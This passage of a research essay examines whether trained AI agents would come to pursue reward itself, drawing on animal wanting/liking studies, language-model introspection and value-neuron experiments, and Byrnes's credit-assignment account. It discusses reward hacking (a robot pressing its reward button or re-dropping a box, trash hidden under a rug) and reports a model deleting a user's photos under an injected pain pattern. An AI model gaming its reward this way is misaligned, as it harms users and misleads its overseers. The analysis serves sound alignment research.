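Wireheading gets its name from experiments in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work to receive an electric current in certain parts of the brain. The rats seem to be strong evidence that animals pursue pleasure for its own sake, but only if the current caused pleasure. Olds soon called those parts of the brain pleasure centres, but in his last publication, in 1977, he considered it an open question whether the current caused pleasure.

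In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested how such currents affect taste. They placed electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, where stimulation makes rats both press levers and eat. With the current on, the rats ate at least four times as much as usual but made no more liking reactions to sugar. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads more, as if the sugar were bitter. The test can't rule out that the current caused some pleasure unrelated to the food.

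Reports from people with electrodes in their brains are more direct, but there are few of them. The psychiatrist Robert Heath described a young man, known as B-19, who eagerly pressed a button to stimulate his own brain. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 pleasure, warmth and a compulsion to masturbate. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that Heath never quoted B-19 as calling it pleasant. They add that the stimulation made him want sex and more stimulation, but never took the place of sex.

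In a 2008 study of people with depression, patients usually couldn't tell whether the electrode in their nucleus accumbens was on. When researchers switched on the current, one man said that he was in Cologne, had never visited its cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again. Neither described any pleasure from the current. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that other electrodes may cause pleasure, and that some relieve pain or anxiety.

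If the trash robot pressed its reward button all day and let the trash pile up, it would be pursuing reward by the choice test, but its pressing would not show that the reward feels good. If wanting alone can keep a rat pressing a lever, an agent could seek reward compulsively even if the first premise were false of it.

### Liking as an early estimate

If liking isn't needed to make an animal seek food, it may have some other use. Dayan's explanation starts from the delay between a bite and its nutritional benefit. He proposes that taste provides an early guess at what a food is worth, and that later signals from the gut can cancel it. He adds this guess to the learning rule as follows:

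δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the temporal-difference error with one new term, φ, a built-in hint about how good a state is. Only changes in φ enter the formula, and Dayan identifies liking with these changes. Computer scientists call this technique potential-based shaping.

If a food is as nourishing as its taste suggests and all the learned values start at 0, φ rises from 0 to 1 when the animal tastes it. This makes δ equal to 1 before any nutrients have arrived, so the animal can learn at once that whatever led to the bite was good. When the gut registers the nutrients, r is 1 and φ drops back to 0. These cancel, so δ is 0 and there is nothing left to correct. Dayan compares liking to a loan that the later signal has to repay.

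Because only changes in φ count, the additions sum to zero whenever φ ends where it began. The hints therefore affect how fast the animal learns but not the values it finally reaches. Less careful hints can distort behaviour. Dayan mentions a simulated bicycle that ended up riding in tiny circles. Under this formula, the additions over each full circle would sum to zero.

The guess can also be wrong. Dayan simulated a very sweet food with no nutrients, for which φ is 2 and r is 0, and a bland but nourishing one, for which φ is 0 and r is 2. The table shows the learned value of the sight of each food in a shortened version of the simulation. This version has three moments (seeing, tasting and digesting the food) and keeps Dayan's learning rate of 0.4.

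| Meals eaten | Sweet food without nutrients | Bland, nourishing food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| Many | 0 | 2 |

The first sweet taste produces a δ of 2, which raises the value of seeing the food from 0 to 0.8. When digestion brings nothing, φ falls from 2 to 0 and δ is −2. This gives the taste a negative learned value, which offsets more of the hint at each later meal. The bland food starts without this boost but overtakes the sweet food by the fourth meal.

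Nobody had run this experiment when Dayan published his account, but related experiments fit the account. In some, a rat licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach, and what reaches the stomach largely determines how much the rat continues to consume. Dayan cites a finding that sugar and the artificial sweetener sucralose cause the same amount of dopamine release in one of the brain regions that dopamine neurons target. We would expect this if taste contributes to δ before the gut has responded.

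On this account, the gut's signal is the reward r, dopamine carries the learning signal δ, and liking is the change in φ. The pleasure of a taste is therefore one input to the learning signal, but it is neither that signal nor the reward. Dayan also considers a version with no separate r, in which evolution has built in several estimates of how well the animal is doing. The gut's signal would then be an estimate too, but it would still correct the estimate from taste.

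An agent that pursued liking would be pursuing a provisional estimate. Suppose the robot's glow comes on when its camera sees something drop into the bin, while its reward depends on how much trash a cleaner weighs that evening. A robot that wanted the glow for its own sake could drop the same empty box into the bin again and again, getting plenty of pleasure but almost no reward. If it learned by Dayan's rule, further training would lower the value of the box trick, as it does for the sweet food. The rule therefore counteracts the pursuit of misleading pleasure, as long as the agent keeps learning and the correcting signal eventually arrives.

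### Whether success would feel good to a trained system

During training, an AI system's reward signal usually comes from outside the system, unlike an animal's. Separate software usually scores a language model's answer only after the model has finished it. A feeling that the model had while writing could therefore not be the score, though it might accompany whatever in the model tends to lead to high scores. After training, the model can keep working without a reward signal.

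There is also a more general argument that success need not feel good. Gradient descent trains a network by changing its parameters in small steps that improve some measure of performance. No term in the REINFORCE rule, for example, stands for feeling. Imagine three robots with identical networks. One feels pleasure whenever it puts a can in the bin, another feels pain and the third feels nothing, but these feelings don't affect what the robots do. All three collect the same cans, receive the same rewards and go through the same updates, so training cannot favour the pleasure over the pain. If a trained system did have feelings, they could become more pleasant as its reward increased, become less pleasant or be unrelated to it.

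Some people extend the evolution analogy to pleasure because we enjoy many things that don't increase our number of descendants. But this is weak evidence that the link between pleasure and reproductive success is arbitrary, because sweet food and sex also feel good, and both helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

The best reply is that the three robots are possible only if feelings do nothing. Suppose instead that the glow helps the robot evaluate its progress. It comes on when things are going well and makes the robot carry on with what it is doing. A robot wired the opposite way, to carry on when things were going badly, would put fewer cans in the bin, and its updates would tend to weaken that wiring. Berridge and Kringelbach argue similarly that evolution would hardly have built and kept the brain's pleasure circuits unless the reactions they produce had helped animals survive.

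Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, can take this reply further. On their view, a state that registered success and made the robot seek more of it could not be an ache, even if people called it one. Someone who rejects functionalism can still imagine a robot in which an ache plays this role, but they would need to explain why pleasure plays it in people.

Defenders of the felt-reward argument also have a reason to assume that feelings have effects. The second premise requires the robot to detect its pleasure and use that information. The robot could not detect a glow that affected nothing in its network, so such a glow could not give it a new goal, even if it came on with every +1. The argument from the three robots is therefore most damaging to the felt-reward argument in the version where feelings have no effects. If feelings have effects, training can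 shape those effects, and the link to reward is no longer arbitrary.

This reply doesn't establish that every trained system enjoys success. A network might learn to grip cans without evaluating how well it is doing, so it would have no evaluation that a feeling could be part of. In some training methods, a separate network estimates value, and engineers can discard it after training. The animal experiments also show that a state can drive an agent towards something without being pleasure. A state in the robot's network that made it approach cans might therefore correspond to wanting rather than liking.

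### What is left of the first premise

If the first premise means that felt pleasure and the training signal are strictly identical, it is false for AI systems whose reward comes from separate software, because the feeling would be in the agent and the signal outside it. The evidence from animals also goes against it, at least if dopamine is the learning signal or if Dayan is right about taste. An engineer could give the robot an internal sign of reward by feeding the +1 into its network at every step, but the sign would feel good only if it also played whatever role makes a state pleasant.

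It could still be true that an agent feels pleasure when it evaluates things as going well, and that this usually happens when its reward is high. This weaker claim would be enough for the rest of the argument as long as the robot is putting trash in the bin, because the pleasure and the +1 would arrive together. It supports the argument less well in the case of the button, because an evaluation that the robot learned from cans and bins might produce no pleasure when the button delivers a +1. A robot that wanted the pleasure would then have no reason to press the button.

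## What an agent could detect about its own reward

The second premise of the felt-reward argument requires an agent to notice its own pleasure, not just feel it. People seem to notice their pleasures easily, but there is evidence that they sometimes miss or misjudge them. For an AI system, we also have to ask whether anything inside it corresponds to its reward.

### How well people notice their own pleasure

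Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make gross errors about their current conscious experience, even after long reflection in good conditions. One of his examples is joy. Most of us have felt it many times, but it is hard to say whether it consists entirely of bodily sensations, or whether all joys have something in common. In his book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, he suspects that most people have a poor sense of what brings them pleasure, and asks whether you really enjoy Christmas.

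In *Introspective Insecurity*, the philosopher Tim Bayne replies that this argument falls short of its aims and suggests that some kinds of experience are harder to introspect than others. If so, our errors about difficult cases may not extend to easy ones. Someone who can't say what all joys share can still tell that a burnt hand hurts. The question about Christmas is difficult partly because you have to remember several days and weigh the good moments against the bad. The robot would only have to notice its glow while it was happening. But to plan for another, it would also need some idea of what causes one, and Schwitzgebel thinks people are bad at judging this.

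Some experiments suggest that people can miss a weak reaction altogether. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005), 39 students classified neutral faces as male or female. Before each one, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to recognise it. Each student was shown eight of these brief faces, which were all happy, all angry or all neutral. The students then rated their mood and poured themselves a fruit-flavoured drink, in either order.

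The faces affected only the thirstier students. The researchers estimated that students well above average in thirst poured 79 millilitres and drank 46 after happy faces, but poured 37 and drank 12 after angry ones. Their mood ratings after happy and angry faces did not differ, even when they gave them immediately. When the students later had to pick which of two faces had flashed up, they were right 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

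In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip. Those who immediately rated the drink were willing to pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. A 20-item questionnaire again showed no reliable change in mood.

Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, had already argued that such effects show unconscious liking, a pleasure reaction that the person does not feel. But in both experiments, the students found the drink equally delicious after happy and angry faces. The faces changed how much they drank, how much they wanted and how much they would pay, which might be wanting without liking. The effect also disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure with faces of the opposite kind.

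The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett also objects, in *Affective realism*, a note on the website of *How Emotions Are Made*, that people in this kind of experiment do have a feeling and are only unaware of its source. The mood ratings count against this explanation, unless the change in feeling was too small for them to capture.

Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness*, describe a similar result with cocaine. In a 1992 study by Fischman and Foltin, recovering addicts could press one button for an injection of 4 to 50 milligrams of cocaine and another for salt water. Even at the lowest dose, they chose cocaine more often, although they reported no more feeling from it than from salt water, showed no change in heart activity, and thought they were sampling the two equally.

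Berridge and colleagues cite people's choices of very low doses of cocaine as evidence of unconscious liking, whereas Anselme and Robinson attribute those choices to unconscious wanting. The choices alone can't settle which interpretation is right, but on either one, a reward changed what people did even though they couldn't report any feeling from it. A robot's internal response to each +1 could likewise affect its behaviour without satisfying the second premise.

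### What there is to detect in an AI system

In ordinary training, the score comes only after a language model has answered, so even perfect introspection while answering would not reveal it. The score then changes the model's weights. The model starts its next answer with these new weights, but with no internal activity left over from earlier answers.

Training leaves traces in a model's weights, and the model can sometimes report them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites experiments in which models trained to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking. A model might infer from its own tendencies what its training had rewarded, but it could reach that conclusion about its past without ever having detected a reward.

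An agent with a value estimate has more to detect, because it carries a prediction of reward that rises and falls as it works. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such predictions in language models that nobody had designed to contain them. They trained a probe, here a small neural network, to read a model's internal activity and predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well after they removed more than 99% of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs value neurons.

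These predictions were only moderately accurate before the model began its answer. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe ranked them correctly 67% of the time on average, across four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would achieve 50%, and ranking the questions by length achieved 62%. The probe's figure was mostly above 80% by the end of the answer.

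Xu and colleagues also found what they call dopamine neurons, which track the temporal-difference error δ. To estimate δ for each paragraph, they had the model finish its answer many times from that point and measured how much the paragraph had changed its success rate. One such neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake.

The model also seems to use its value neurons. Switching off the top 1% of them in a single layer cut its accuracy on a maths test from 75% to 20%, on average across the four layers tested. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the neurons they selected may overlap with ones whose activity is unusually large.

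In this study, "reward" means getting the answer right, so the value neurons might represent the model's chance of being correct rather than its chance of being rewarded. These two chances are correlated whenever a grader rewards correct answers. To tell which one the neurons represent, researchers would need cases where the two differ, such as a wrong answer that the model expects the grader to accept.

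*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also finds that probes can predict a model's success from its activity before it answers, but that simple probes do worse when the model reasons at length. In one such case, a simple probe ranked outcomes correctly 64% of the time and a more flexible one 76%. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) finds that a linear formula applied to a numerical summary of the question can predict much of the variation in a model's average score from an automatic grader. A model could therefore predict its reward using only the question, which an observer can also see.

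Some evidence also links reward to emotion. According to Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Han and colleagues compared a model's activity during rewarded and punished attempts at a neutral task. The patterns they found lined up with the model's representations of positive and negative emotions, tracked its progress towards the goal, and affected behaviour such as backtracking. This is roughly what we would expect if success felt good to the model. But *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a finding that probes for emotion in language models track the emotions of any character in the text. A model might therefore represent its own success as good in the same way it represents a fictional character's.

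Reward is easiest to detect when it appears in the agent's input, as it did for Wang and colleagues' slot-machine network. A language model can likewise read scores in its prompt. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that simple probes can recover these scores from the model's later layers, accounting for more than 85% of their variation in the best case. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) found features resembling δ in a model that learned simple tasks from rewards in its prompt. These models get information about their reward by reading the prompt, so anyone else who read it would have the same information.

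Engineers can also build an agent that monitors its reward. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent that infers from its own reward signal whether it is in a state the researchers call pain. This inference gives it an extra incentive to explore. When the researchers distorted the inference to resemble chronic pain, the agent developed complex behaviour similar to addiction. An agent like this could count as introspective under Kammerer and Frankish's broad definition if its "pain" counts as a mental state, but that would give us no reason to think it feels anything.

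### Asking language models about their own states

If a model reported that its reward was high, it might have introspected or inferred this from its own answer. Philosophers use the term privileged access for knowledge of one's own mind that others can get only indirectly. You feel your own hunger, for example, but other people must infer it from your expression or what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a language model that correctly reported its temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is. Another model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text, so the report was not evidence of privileged access.

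The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that other tests have given mixed results. In one, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, avoids the problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey recorded the activity of Claude models just before they answered a request to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted their average activity for other words to get a pattern representing the concept of dust. After explaining to the model that researchers could inject thoughts in this way, Lindsey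 added the pattern to its activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Most failures were simple denials. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested any awareness of the concept.

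Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, other than by the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it. Injecting "love" into a model might not meet this last condition, because the injection could lead the model to write that it is thinking about love just by making that word more likely. Asking the model whether it has an unexpected thought makes this explanation less plausible, but Lindsey accepts that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own state.

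Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent responses and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong one, it was "apple" in three cases out of four. If the models were detecting the concepts, their wrong guesses would likely be related to the right answers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it.

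Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect even the injection as such. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had passed the original test often labelled these trials as injections, and still confused the two when offered a separate answer for each. This is consistent with models reacting to anything irregular. A simple rule that flagged unusually strong activity in the model could detect many injections without representing the model's own states.

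*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the mechanism in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress others that would make the model answer "no". Largely separate mechanisms in later layers identify the concept.

The study also suggests that models can detect more than they report. Weakening the model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection inside a Qwen model that denied any injection in its answers. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised the model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

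With this document, the model's responses also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. If the concepts were equally likely, identifying them perfectly would give 3.17 bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model detects more than the mere presence of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model recognises it.

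### Why reward is harder to detect than a planted concept

An injected concept such as bread is unrelated to a question about the model's own thoughts, so a mechanism that responds to disturbances can detect it. A prediction of reward would be part of the model's normal activity and might not trigger the same mechanism. Even if the model detected a change, it would still have to recognise that the change was related to reward, and these models are worst at recognising content. The prompt in these experiments also tells the model what kind of thing to look for.

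The two abilities may still be related. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that in models trained to report low-level signals in their own activity, the components that detect anomalies also help to report signals that arise naturally. This suggests that a model could report a reward prediction too, but it would probably need training to do so.

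Patterns associated with pain and pleasure are a closer test of whether a model could detect its own reward than patterns for bread or apples. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a pattern that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other related states. Ferrara added it to the activity of three open models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them to choose what had changed: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, never chose pain in 2,880 trials with an injected state. Keeping the pattern active during the question hardly helped. At the normal strength, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

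A probe could still distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy at the point where each model began its report. The pattern also affected what the largest model did. When it had to choose between a button that would delete a user's photographs and one that would turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and 16% to 29% under the sadness pattern. Larger models might report the pain pattern more often, because these models are fairly small and Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models.

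Berg and Kaiser found a similar effect on choice with patterns for good and bad feelings. A model wrote short passages about two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2. The researchers then had it reread the whole text, adding a positive or negative pattern only while it processed the passages about one zone. They removed the pattern before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, but the model's stored record of processing it differed. In five of the seven models tested, a positive pattern reliably made the model favour that zone and a negative pattern reliably made the model avoid it. Stronger patterns had larger effects.

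Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models represented the pattern as a property of the zone. The models did not seem to treat it as a memory of their own feelings. The effect was about the same size when the passages described someone else's visit, and it carried over to predictions about a person who had never been to either zone. A robot could similarly come to represent the bin as a good place without representing that being there gives it a glow.

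Berg and Kaiser also let one model control the patterns itself, without telling it what the patterns did. It regularly removed the negative pattern, more often than it removed random ones, but it did not tend to switch on the positive pattern. This is weak evidence against a general desire for positive states, at least in this model.

### Having a state, using it and knowing it as reward

These findings suggest that an agent can have three levels of access to its reward: having an internal state that correlates with the reward, using that state to make choices, and recognizing it as its reward. The robot has such a state if some feature in its network is reliably active when a +1 is coming. Someone with a probe could read the feature even if it didn't affect the robot's behavior. Xu and colleagues' probes are evidence that language models have this kind of state, at least for being correct.

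The robot uses the state if changing it would change the robot's choices, for example by making the robot return to places where the feature was active. Ferrara's largest model used the pain pattern in this sense, and the people who preferred a dose of cocaine they could not feel may have used an unconscious state too. Using a state doesn't require introspection. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model that classifies text as positive or negative uses its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody takes this as evidence of introspection.

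To know the state as its reward, the robot must represent it as something that happens to it when things go well, even if only as "the feeling I get at the bin". It could then think about the glow while not feeling it, and compare two plans by how much glow each would bring. The second premise requires this kind of knowledge. A model could know its reward by reading its score in a prompt, but that would not be introspection. None of these experiments found a language model recognising an internal prediction as its own reward.

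Training might teach a model to recognise a state it already uses. Ferrara trained a small set of extra weights on 80 tasks, and the two smaller models then correctly reported which pattern was present on all 40 new tasks. However, this ability transferred poorly to states left out of the training, so a model that learned to report pain would probably need separate training to recognise its reward.

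## How training could attach value to a feeling

Suppose the trash robot can recognise its glow as the feeling it gets at the bin. According to the third premise of the felt-reward argument, credit assignment will then attach value to the glow, because the robot represents it when reward arrives. But the robot also represents cans, grips and bins at that moment, so the glow may get only a small part of the credit.

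Steve Byrnes, who commented on Turner's essay, describes how this would work in what he calls brain-like AGI, a type of AI that nobody has built. It would have general abilities like ours and use roughly the learning methods he thinks the brain uses. One learning process would build a world-model by predicting what the agent will sense next and correcting the errors. Another would update the agent's value estimates, and so its desires, when reward arrives. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives an example of each. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your beliefs but not your desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it makes you want to do it again.

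### Wanting requires a concept

Byrnes shares the felt-reward argument's assumption that an agent can want only what it represents. A brain-like agent can therefore want reward only if its world-model contains a concept of reward and credit assignment marks that concept as good. He counts the idea of feeling good as a reward concept, but notes that wanting to feel good is not quite the same as wanting a high reward signal.

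In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes suggests how such a concept could form. Valence is his term for how good or bad a thought seems to the brain at a given moment, which determines whether the thought stays or gives way to another. He thinks the brain also receives valence as a sense input, alongside hunger, balance and pain. The world-model learns to predict this input and uses it to sort things into categories, such as "pest" and "trouble", which group things partly by how we feel about them. An agent with this kind of input could easily form a concept of things going well, which would be much harder for the robot in the REINFORCE examples because it had no such input.

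### Which concepts get the credit

Byrnes's basic rule is that whatever thought is active when a reward arrives gets the credit for it, even if the two are unrelated. Someone who wins a prize might come to value hard work or the lucky underwear they had on, depending on which they were thinking about when they won.

The rule is sensitive to timing. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's TV show, when someone punches him in the back. If credit assignment acted instantly, he would associate the show with pain. He thinks the brain mostly avoids this because attention moves to the pain and its apparent cause before credit assignment acts.

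The same delay could let the glow get credit immediately, even though the glow comes too late to contribute to the robot's first success. This can happen if the robot's attention moves to the glow before training assigns credit.

A pleasure that lasts has more time to gain value. *Valence series appendix A* gives the example of someone who spends ten seconds enjoying a massage and thinking about nothing else. Throughout those ten seconds, a pleasure signal in the brain raises the value estimate for the experience. When the person wonders a week later whether to book another massage, they imagine having one. This thought resembles the original experience, so it takes on some of that experience's value.

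In this example, pleasure is the correct answer that the value estimate learns to match. Byrnes thinks something similar happens when a thirsty person feels water on their tongue. When someone works on a maths problem in their head, pleasure has less influence, and earlier estimates learn mainly from later ones. Dayan gives pleasure a smaller role, because he treats the pleasure of a taste as a first guess that the gut can correct. If Byrnes is right, pleasure in animals is closer to a training signal than Dayan's account suggests. But Byrnes put less thought into the appendix than into the rest of the series, and he gave a 30% chance that he would think it importantly wrong within a year or two.

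Learners can also have built-in biases about what gets credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds. The delay can be built in too. Nausea makes an animal avoid tastes from a few hours earlier, which is about how long bad food takes to make it ill. An engineer could bias the robot similarly. If the part of its network that estimates value received input only from the camera, the glow could never gain value, however strongly the robot felt it.

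Once a learner can predict a reward from one cue, it also tends to give little credit to cues added later, because accurate predictions leave no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. For example, an animal that has learned that a light signals food will learn little about a sound that later accompanies the light. If the robot could already predict its reward from the sight of a can when it first noticed its glow, the glow would gain little value.

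### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which makes an agent want a higher reward signal, other things equal, from a strong one, which makes it willing to do anything to get that signal. If we roughly equate a wireheading drive with the desire to feel good, most people have only the weak one, since they don't usually do others serious harm to be slightly more comfortable.

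Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to resemble people in this respect. He thinks a strong drive is easy to avoid, because credit assignment only has to mark something other than the reward concept as good. The robot is nearly always thinking about cans or bins when it gets its reward, so some of the credit will go to them.

Preventing a weak drive is much harder. An agent that understands itself has a concept of reward, which is relevant whenever reward arrives. Byrnes suggests that engineers might reduce the drive through timing and built-in biases. To remove it completely, they would probably have to find the reward concept inside the agent and disconnect it from the value estimates. He also warns that an agent with a weak drive might modify itself into one with a strong drive.

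An agent's drive could fall anywhere between these two. A robot might press its reward button in every test and still care slightly about clean floors. It wouldn't have a strong wireheading drive, because there are things it wouldn't do for reward, but it would count as pursuing reward under the choice test. So even if strong drives are as easy to avoid as Byrnes thinks, trained agents could still commonly pursue reward.

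### Knowing about cocaine and using it

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels mostly neutral when he imagines taking it. He says this is because credit assignment responds strongly to experiencing an intense feeling and hardly at all to hearing about one. This is also why people can get addicted to cocaine by using it but not by reading about it.

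A brain-like agent could know exactly what its reward button does and have no urge to press it. This is because it ranks plans by its current value estimates, even if it knows that they don't match the reward it would get. An agent that ranked plans by predicted reward would choose the button without ever having tried it.

Byrnes applies this to a real button in *Reward button alignment*. He thinks the designers of a brain-like AGI could make it want someone to press a reward button by giving it a few "hits", but not just by telling it about the button. Similarly, after one delicious meal at a restaurant, you can go to considerable trouble to eat there again, including working out which bus to take.

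The cocaine example doesn't show that credit assignment needs a conscious feeling. Reading about cocaine can't reproduce any of the drug's effects on the brain, and the feeling is only one of them. The recovering addicts in Fischman and Foltin's study preferred even a dose they did not report feeling.

Hearsay may also have more influence on an agent that already values feeling good. Byrnes considers a smoker who has never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend says they satisfy in every way cigarettes do but are cheaper and healthier, and the smoker believes this completely. It seems the smoker would agree to switch without trying one, because the new idea is linked to feelings the smoker already wants. Byrnes also argues the other side, that the smoker may also value smoking real cigarettes, which no substitute can provide.

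A robot that valued its glow might likewise want to press a button it had never touched, if it believed the button would produce the glow. This doesn't fit easily with Byrnes's indifference to cocaine, since he presumably likes feeling good and believes cocaine would make him feel good. One explanation is that his belief doesn't bring the feeling vividly to mind, whereas the smoker remembers what satisfying a craving feels like.

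### How credit divides between a task and a feeling

A simple calculation illustrates how timing, breadth of training and vividness could affect the result. It is not part of Byrnes's account.

A robot learns N different household tasks, and each success brings a reward of 1. Each task has its own feature, such as a can in view or a dirty plate in view. One further feature is active in every task: the robot's anticipation of a good feeling. The robot predicts its reward in task i as follows:

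predicted reward = wᵢ + s × v

Here wᵢ is the weight on the feature for task i, and v is the weight on the anticipated feeling. The salience s is how active the anticipated feeling is compared with the task feature. All the weights start at 0. After each success, the robot subtracts its prediction from the reward to get the error. It then multiplies the learning rate, the error and each active feature's activity, and adds the result to that feature's weight.

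With one task, a salience of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first error is 1, so both weights rise to 0.1. The next prediction is 0.2, so the error is 0.8 and both weights rise to 0.18. The weights keep rising by equal amounts until they level off at 0.5 each, where the prediction equals the reward.

Now suppose the robot practises nine tasks in turn. The weight on the can changes only when the robot puts away trash, and the weight on the plate changes only when it washes up. The weight on the feeling changes every time, so it always equals the sum of the nine task weights. Each task weight ends at 0.1 and the feeling's weight at 0.9. With N tasks, the feeling accounts for N/(N + 1) of the predicted reward.

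A fainter feeling loses out twice, because its weight grows more slowly and each unit of weight adds less to the prediction. Its share is:

Ns² / (1 + Ns²)

If the anticipated feeling is a tenth as active as the task features, its share after nine tasks is about 0.08. The share would reach one half after 100 tasks.

The order of learning also affects the feeling's final weight. Suppose the robot has two tasks, putting away trash and washing up, and fully learns the first before it can anticipate the feeling. The weight on the can is then already 1 when the robot starts practising both tasks with the feeling present. Learning to wash up raises the feeling's weight, so the robot expects too much reward from putting away trash. The resulting errors lower the weights on both the can and the feeling. The feeling ends with a weight of 1/3, instead of the 2/3 it would have reached if it had been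 present from the start.

| Number of tasks | Salience | Tasks learned before the feeling | Feeling's share | Task's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

These shares also predict what the robot would do in the choice test, if it chooses the option it expects to be more rewarding. The button offers the feeling without the task, and the clean room with the reward switched off offers the task without the feeling. A robot that anticipated the feeling vividly from the start of nine tasks would value the button at 0.9 and the clean room at 0.1, so it would press the button. If it had learned eight of the tasks before the feeling appeared, the values would be reversed and it would clean the room. Neither robot would have a strong wireheading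 drive, because both give some value to the task.

A feeling that was faint during training could still become important if something later made it vivid. In the case with a salience of 0.1, the feeling's weight is 0.83, and it has little effect only because its feature is barely active. If seeing the button made the robot anticipate the feeling at full strength, the robot would value the button at 0.83, not far below the 0.92 it gives the task.

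### Broad training and other shared features

The calculation supports Turner's remark that broad training could reinforce thoughts about reward on every task. If a vivid feeling is present from the start, two tasks are enough for it to outweigh either one. Language models train on a far wider range of tasks, so any representation of reward present on every task could gain a lot of credit.

But broad training also favours the rewarded activities themselves, as Turner noted. Suppose that in all nine tasks the robot also represents that it is doing what someone asked. This feature is as vivid as the anticipated feeling and gets the same credit, so both end with a weight of 0.47, and each task feature ends with 0.05. A clean room with no reward now includes both the task and having done as asked, worth 0.53 together, while the button gives only the feeling, worth 0.47. The robot would choose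 to clean the room, so one general concept of doing its job is enough to reverse the result.

The two general concepts get equal credit only while they predict reward equally well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes the heuristic that, all else equal, AI systems are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. If the person scoring the robot sometimes rewards it when it has hidden trash under a rug, doing as asked will not predict every reward. The anticipated feeling may predict these rewards too, if the robot can foresee them.

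Training on cases that separate the feeling from the task can shift nearly all the value to the feeling. The robot that learned a single task gave the can and the feeling weights of 0.5 each. If it then presses the button and gets a reward of 1, it will have predicted only 0.5, and the error will raise the feeling's weight but not the can's. If it keeps pressing the button and also keeps putting away trash, the feeling's weight will approach 1 and the can's will approach 0.

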